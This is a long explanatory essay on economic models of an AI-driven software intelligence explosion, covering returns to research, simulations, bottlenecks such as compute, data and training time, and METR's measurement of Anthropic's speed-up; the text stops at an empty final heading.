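Let A stand for the quality of AI software. The simplest way to measure it is by how much research the same chips can do, so that when A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

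dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **dA/dt** is the speed at which the software improves.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they get in each other's way.
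- **β** (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A reduces the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve by about 19%.

With a fixed human staff, growth slows down as ideas get harder to find. AI changes this because better software also increases the amount of labour. If AI does all the research, the labour available is

L = C·A

where C is the computing power that the company uses to run its AI researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

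dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) if C stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, but ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.81. Together, these effects make the growth rate 1.23 times as high, so the next doubling takes 81% as long as the previous one.

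The returns to research effort, r, express the same condition as a single number, but researchers define r in two ways. Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ/β, and Ord uses the exponent 1+λ−β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they agree on whether progress accelerates. Otherwise their values differ. In the example, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3. From here on, r means the ratio.

The table shows what the equations imply if the first doubling of A takes six months. The numbers are illustrative, and every row uses λ = 0.6.

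| λ − β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.3 | 0.67 | 39 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. All three cases start at the same speed and would be hard to tell apart in the first year. The second doubling takes about five months in the top row and a little over seven in the bottom row, a difference well within the error of most measurements of AI progress.

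The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, r would still be 2, but ten doublings would take 45 months instead of 28.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared growth in the number of research papers, a proxy for research effort, with the rate at which the software became more efficient. If r is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency, and if r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

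Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, so acceleration looks likely there. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, are wide enough to include both rapid acceleration and progress that soon fades.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models, for example, rely on a way of connecting layers that owes much to work in computer vision, and a count of papers about language leaves out that work. The data on results are also sparse. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

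A second method uses data from OpenAI. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of the cost of research, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of about 0.95.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach almost the same number. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which puts r at about 1, close enough to the dividing line that small changes to the data would move it to either side. The estimates of algorithmic progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only small training runs and others cover every stage of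 development. If research effort triples each year, the lowest of these rates gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1.

The existing estimates could also be biased in either direction. The OpenAI data leave out academic research, which the company draws on. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But all the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Some apparent software improvements may have been possible only because researchers had more chips, in which case r would be lower on a fixed set of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI labour can only partly make up for a fixed supply of compute for experiments, their estimates fall by about two-thirds, which puts them all below 1.

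### Ten times faster within 18 months

Chan and colleagues use the higher estimates, from the paper counts, to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so the difference is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace for training efficiency. After about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, so a year of software progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

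A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this problem. They say the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is more reliable.

But the date depends heavily on the separate values. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. If λ is 0.6, it takes about three years. Each scenario counts as an intelligence explosion, but the slower ones would give people considerably more time to notice and respond.

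The calculation is cautious in that it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers take over from thousands of people. But it assumes that r doesn't fall as the software improves and that nothing else limits progress, such as a shortage of compute or data, tasks that AI cannot do, or the time training takes.

The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times over. The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though real researchers would still be waiting for their first experiments to finish.

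### Acceleration before full automation

People still do part of the research at AI companies, so L = C·A does not yet hold. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. It multiplies three quantities:

- r
- how much effective research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

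Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is above 1. When AI does all the research and labour grows in step with A, the second and third quantities multiply to 1, so whether progress can sustain its acceleration depends only on r.

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's capabilities index to estimate how far AI companies are from this point. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, so each point must raise it by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9% for recent models, below the required 15%, but they think this figure has been rising. They made this estimate in September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

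Under this condition, full automation also does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If a company had a fully automated research staff and an r of 0.7, its research would probably speed up greatly at first, then slow down as ideas became harder to find. If r is well above 1, progress could accelerate before full automation, once AI does most of the research, at least until the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck.

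Acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, and call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive while that process was improving, then stall unless AI had learned to improve the other one too.

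### Generation time

If r is above 1, the equations predict that A will become infinite on a particular date. In the top row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 32 months. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, which is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. Most researchers assume that the equations stop being accurate before that date.

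Ord's correction applies to the curve before then. A company benefits from a gain in software only after a full generation time, which is how long it takes to design, train and start using a new system. The equation instead treats self-improvement as continuous, as if every small gain instantly helped with the next.

If every generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after two years, no matter how large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If the first generation doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by 8 and the fourth by 16, A is 1,024 times as large after one year. The following year would bring far larger gains, but the curve would have no vertical asymptote.

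A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, they take two years in total. If they take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no asymptote. When generation times do shrink fast enough, even a modest, fixed gain per generation produces an asymptote.

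Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvements, such as rewriting an AI agent's instructions, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of the system and probably run out quickly. Better training methods take months to develop and use, and new chip-making machines can take decades. AI could greatly shorten many of these cycles, but each probably has a minimum length.

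Progress could still be extremely fast at that minimum. Suppose that each generation in the top row of the table doubles A and takes at least a month. The first nine doublings take 27 months, as before, and after that A doubles every month. By about month 32, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, A is about 16,000 times its starting value and is growing about 4,000-fold a year.

The generation time also helps check the prediction of tenfold faster progress, which would mean software quality doubling about every two weeks. If a new generation took three months, each one would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last. A company could presumably keep this pace only by training new models much faster or by continually improving the ones it already had.

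Ord considers the following sequence plausible. Progress starts at the steady exponential pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, making this the most explosive period. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, the software approaches some limit and improvement tails off.

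This makes an intelligence explosion hard to recognise from early data. Researchers could see growth rates rising without knowing how long the rise will last, because that depends on how short the generation time can get and how far away the limits are. An end to the acceleration would not make the situation safe, either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

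### More researchers and smarter researchers

The equations describe growth in the amount of research labour. If A measures only efficiency, the AI researchers at the end are no more intelligent than those at the start, but the same chips can run many more of them. Ord therefore calls the process a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

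More copies of an AI cannot always make up for limited ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. To reach superintelligence, the enlarged AI workforce has to discover how to make AI more capable as well as cheaper.

A company with a more efficient training method has a reason to train a more capable model on the same chips, since that model may be worth more than a larger number of the old ones. Chan and colleagues account for this by assuming that gains in capability are worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption may be too cautious, since one brilliant researcher can solve problems that many mediocre ones cannot. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.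 If so, an r that measured growth in intelligence would be lower than the published estimates.

Superintelligence also requires abilities well beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. A company could therefore have an AI that is far better than people at making training more efficient but only somewhat better than before at running a business or negotiating a treaty.

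How far the gains spread probably depends on feedback. AI has recently improved most where a computer can check the answer. Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI excellent at work with no clear way to score the results. For such work, AI may need new kinds of training data, experience in the real world or a new method of learning. No one has shown that a narrow explosion would eventually become a broad one, but the main reason to think so is that a very capable AI researcher might find that method.

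Genewein and colleagues suggest another way for a larger workforce to produce superintelligence. They measure it against tens of thousands of coordinated experts, and they allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working together. Such a group would have advantages that no human organisation has:

- A company can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, so it has to train a specialist only once.
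- Copies can share what they learn directly, without having to explain it in words.
- Faster chips make each copy think faster.
- Each copy can take in several books in seconds and remember far more than a person can.

A group of AIs that were individually no better than good human researchers might therefore outperform an entire research field. This is more plausible for problems that divide neatly into parts than for those that depend on a single difficult insight. Genewein and colleagues list four routes to superintelligence: more compute, fundamentally new kinds of AI, self-improvement, and collectives of AIs. They expect that several could operate at once.

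Progress along any of these routes could stop early. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best performance possible with neural networks or silicon chips and the information available in the training data. An intelligence explosion could reach one of these ceilings well below the theoretical limits of intelligence. Whether that level would count as superintelligence depends on how much room for improvement remains when AI takes over research.

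### A simulation of size and speed

The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes such a ceiling. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Its simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays fixed from then on. The simulation draws values for the main quantities at random from the ranges below and calculates how quickly AI progresses.

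| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

As the software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero. The results measure AI progress from all sources, and Forethought assumes that software has recently contributed half of it. Three years of total progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. The next table gives the probabilities to one significant figure because Forethought thinks greater precision isn't justified. In the "gradual" version, AI speeds up research step by step before full automation.

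| Result | Main version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 20% | 30% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 40% | 50% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 10% | 20% |

In a third version, the company must retrain its models from scratch and speed up training as progress accelerates, and the results are almost the same as in the main version. Forethought concludes that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be more than ten times as fast. It does not expect progress to be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

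Much of the result comes from the immediate speed-up. At the median values, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the software's starting point and its ceiling. Progress then slows, but it starts so fast that several years' worth can still happen in one year. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect a large, temporary burst of progress.

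Forethought based the speed-up partly on a survey of only five AI researchers. Their direct answers implied a tenfold speed-up of software progress on average. When they estimated the sources of the gain separately, the total was 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold, and Forethought chose a median of eightfold to be cautious.

Forethought's value for r depends even more on judgement. It started from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because better training also makes AI more capable. It then raised this to about 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It reduced the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer develop algorithms for ever larger sets of chips, and to 1.2 because easy improvements would run out before full automation. Each step is reasonable, but a slightly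 different choice at any of them could push r below 1.

How far AI can improve before it reaches a limit is the most speculative quantity. By one estimate, the brain does about 10^24 calculations to learn everything a person learns in a lifetime. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28, so AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matches human learning. Human learning could itself be much more efficient, since people see relatively little data for the size of their brains and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Forethought estimates the total room for improvement at a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16.

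The largest historical gain in training efficiency that Forethought could find was about a hundredfold over three years, so even the low end of its range is far beyond anything researchers have achieved so far. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-driven explosion would continue past about a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, AI progress would speed up only briefly, and the software gains would equal roughly one year of overall progress at the recent rate.

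Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and OpenAI's o3. Forethought also uses an estimate by Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress might bring. A company that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would be ahead of the best human experts by about three times the gap between those experts and the median expert. That would meet the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence if the lead extended to virtually all cognitive tasks. In the simulation, the chance of six years of progress in a single year is between 20% and 60%.

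Compute would probably keep growing during an intelligence explosion, which would make progress faster than in the simulation. On the other hand, Forethought assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or consider the legal risks. The probabilities therefore apply to a company that lets its AI continue the research as fast as it can.

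## What could slow self-improvement

Even if r is above 1, a shortage of something other than ideas could hold back self-improvement. A company needs chips to test its ideas, people to do the work AI cannot yet do, time to train each new model and data to train it on. A shortage of any of these might prevent an intelligence explosion, or it might only delay one or cap its speed. Progress could still be very fast under a cap. At 30 times today's pace, a decade of progress would take four months.

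### Compute for experiments

Two inputs are complements if more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A bakery short of ovens gains little from hiring more bakers, because they have to queue for the ovens. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other. A bakery short of mixing machines can hire people to knead by hand.

More researchers may or may not make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and its research workforce grows tenfold. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, most of the new ideas go untested. But if the larger workforce can design experiments that give the same information with a tenth of the compute, the company can test ten times as many ideas.

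Researchers and chips are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much a company could multiply its research effort by adding labour to a fixed stock of chips, if labour and chips start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
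| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor (σ) is 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. The share of a company's research budget spent on chips would have fallen if it needed chips and researchers in fixed proportions, and risen if it could easily replace researchers with chips. The share rose, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

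They then repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even though chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they could not do without these experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

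The answer therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they don't, the first estimate applies and an explosion depends on r. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if they do, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. Their result still allows a large but limited acceleration if σ is only slightly below 1. But allowing for measurement error, σ in the second version is unlikely to be much above 0.7, and a value of 0.7 would cap research effort at about five times its starting level.

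Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took their ratio of research to training compute from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but there is no public record of whether it did.

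The first estimate also varies more across robustness checks than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the results similar. When they calculate the price of compute differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and chips complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they get 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says the underlying disagreement is whether the most important improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve those extrapolations. If a company can rely on experiments a thousandth the size of its largest training run, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. If AIs doing the research learned to rely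 on experiments ten times smaller still, the same chips could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu exclude this possibility by assuming that AI is no better than people at extrapolating.

Small experiments, however, could miss or undervalue innovations that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for the first stage of training have improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

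A σ of zero is implausible for all AI research, given how much companies already learn from small experiments. A σ somewhat below 1 is much more plausible, and it would limit the speed of research without necessarily preventing several years' worth of progress in a single year.

### Work that AI cannot yet do

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go, a limit now known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except ten days of human work. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes about 11 days. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it can go at most ten times faster.

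The usual reply is that the human share will not stay at 10%. If it falls to 5%, the limit on the speedup rises to 20 times, and at 1% it rises to 100 times. Whether human work holds back an explosion then depends on how quickly that share shrinks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this race into a model of AI research. The human share keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero, so AI never fully automates research. With people alone as the baseline, and h as the share of tasks that only people can do, the most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by is

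h^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra output on one research task can make up for less on another. If σ is zero, the formula reduces to 1/h, which is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit for a human share of 10% from 10 times to about 370 times. A company could approach that limit only with a vast amount of AI labour.

In the model, self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI to become capable of new tasks quickly enough to keep raising the limit, and efficient enough for the same chips to supply much more labour. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, while capability gains alone force the company to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

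Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research, similar to r, that must be above 1. To estimate the return for capability, he combines the growth in METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. He uses these to calculate, for example, what fraction of the remaining human tasks AI could do if its horizon doubled. His central estimate of the return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of his simulations, and the return for efficiency is the lower of the two in 80%.

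This result would surprise anyone who expects human judgement to be the main obstacle, but it depends on the human share of research continuing to shrink at a steady rate. The evidence for that comes largely from software tasks with clear goals. If AI never learned to do the last 2% of research, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 50 times. That would rule out endless acceleration but still allow an intelligence explosion.

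Tadepalli's model includes only the compute a company uses to run its AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training would also lower the 49% figure.

### More chips and a larger economy

Most of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, but the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research at once. Progress in one field, such as software, makes research in others, such as chip design, more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

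Software research does not have to sustain the acceleration by itself. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the strengths of three feedback loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the loop through better algorithms has a strength of 0.7, so an acceleration driven by software alone would fade. If extra money for training compute and data adds 0.2, and extra money for research compute adds another 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

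Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on recent trends, in which software research is fully automated and 5% of research in other fields is automated. The simulation reaches a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. They also find that tasks that resist automation do not prevent this outcome if the rest are automated quickly enough.

Feedback loops that involve hardware are slower than those in software alone, because factories take years to build and revenue from new chips has to cover their cost before it can fund more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the loops outside software will take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software. If the software loop stalls for lack of compute, these slower loops could restart it, so a chip shortage may delay self-improvement rather than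 end it. The slower loops also depend on customers paying for AI, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect could hold them back.

### Training runs and work that must happen in order

Training runs of three months or more set a minimum time between model generations, however many AI researchers are available. More efficient training can shorten that time. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a company can match last year's three-month run in one month on the same chips, or train for the full three months and get a better model. Choosing the one-month run gives up two-thirds of the compute, which is equivalent to about a year of algorithmic progress at the recent pace. If research were already going ten times faster, it would make up that loss in about five weeks. Long training runs are therefore a bigger obstacle at the start of an intelligence explosion than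 later on.

AI has begun to speed up AI development, but the gains are small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train language models by 1%.

A company can also avoid full training runs for a while by repeatedly improving the same model. It can, for instance, train the model further on problems whose answers can be checked, or give it better tools. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go. Forethought found that retraining makes little difference, assuming that companies can also speed up training.

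Training is one example of work that can't all be done in parallel. The standard equations don't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but each experiment includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Faster chips would shorten that wait.

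Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model may be good at sharing information but bad at having different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Better tools can raise these limits. Anthropic, for example, has developed teams of agents that can divide up a project. If such tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, standard predictions of an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects automated research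 to produce an explosion of some kind, but he thinks forecasts of its timing leave out an important quantity that few people have studied.

### Data and slow feedback

The supply of new text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Human experts can write extra examples for now, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

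Models can produce their own data in programming, mathematics and much of AI research, because a computer can check their attempts. Experiments in biology take longer. An agent that tests code every ten minutes gets more than 50,000 results a year, but only 26 if each test requires growing cells for two weeks. A laboratory can run many cell cultures at once, but it still has only 26 chances a year to learn from one round before planning the next. The results are also noisier and cost more.

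A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven than to stop it. Superintelligence could arrive years after AI research accelerates, once AI has learned from enough real-world experiments in other fields.

Data could still limit the software loop directly. Epoch AI suggests that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of what researchers have measured as software progress. If people produced most of that data, adding AI workers would speed up progress only if they could produce such data too. Cunningham and colleagues cite more optimistic work, which concludes that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the data they already have. Both views could be right, but for different stages of training.

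### What AI researchers think the obstacles are

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. Academics disagreed more among themselves, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

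Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. The most common concern, raised by 15 researchers, was the difference between having research ideas and carrying them out. Many of them expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. Two said the hard part is judging ideas, since an AI can easily produce thousands but someone has to pick the few worth testing. Tadepalli's model assumes AI will gradually take over this kind of judgement too.

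The split between companies and universities may partly reflect culture. One former company researcher said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some academics said that scepticism is part of their culture and that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career.

The numbers show which concerns are common among people who have thought about the subject, but they don't measure how common those concerns are across the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also predate most of the progress in AI agents. One company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and guessed it was about five doublings away. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at most about 1.3 doublings short of that milestone.

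### Evidence that could settle the disputes

The obstacles differ in how much they could do at worst, and each calls for different evidence.

| Obstacle | Most serious likely effect | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Prevents an explosion if experiments must grow with training runs, otherwise caps its speed | Research teams with randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute |
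| Tasks only people can do | Cap the speed if their share stops shrinking | Company records of which research tasks still need people |
| Coordination and work in sequence | End the acceleration at a faster pace than today's | Growing groups of AI agents working on one problem for a fixed time |
| Long training runs | Delay each generation | Length of runs, and how much models improve between them |
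| Scarce data | Delays progress in fields with slow feedback | Tests that separate better data from better algorithms |

A randomised trial of labour and compute would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could show whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is close to zero, because extra researchers would then add almost nothing, but it could not easily distinguish higher values. If labour and compute are equally important, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 40% when σ is 0.83 and by 47% when it is 2.58, yet only at the lower value is there a limit to how far adding researchers can raise research effort without more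 compute. A tenfold increase in AI labour would make the difference much clearer, multiplying research effort by 2.8 at the lower value and 4.6 at the higher one.

Trammell proposes testing coordination by giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Keeping the time fixed would separate the losses from crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The results would be less informative about frontier research, where experiments are larger and goals less clear.

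In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose separating the contribution of data from that of algorithms. For example, a company could train one model with old algorithms on new data and another with new algorithms on old data. Repeating the comparison with models of several sizes would also show which improvements depend on scale, which would help resolve the dispute over compute.

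Some of the most useful evidence requires no experiment. Companies know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues could find no public figures for spending on running AI researchers. Public estimates of the compute used to train models have also been uncertain since 2024, which makes it hard to tell how fast efficiency is improving. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happens in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

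## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic has given outsiders access to some of these records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside the company to find out how much faster its models were improving, how much of the gain came from AI, and what might stop it. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

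METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x. At 1.3x, a year now produces about 16 months of progress at the old pace, and at 3x it produces three years.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's analysis took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's own estimates of how efficient its algorithms had become. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

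The main public measurement comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR interprets this as Anthropic making roughly two years of progress in one. The index has no natural unit, so this holds only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024.

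The estimate depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Before METR included the newest models, the estimate was 1.7, which Anthropic had published in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

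The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR made in its analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, part of the measured acceleration probably comes from an error in the baseline.

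### What caused the acceleration

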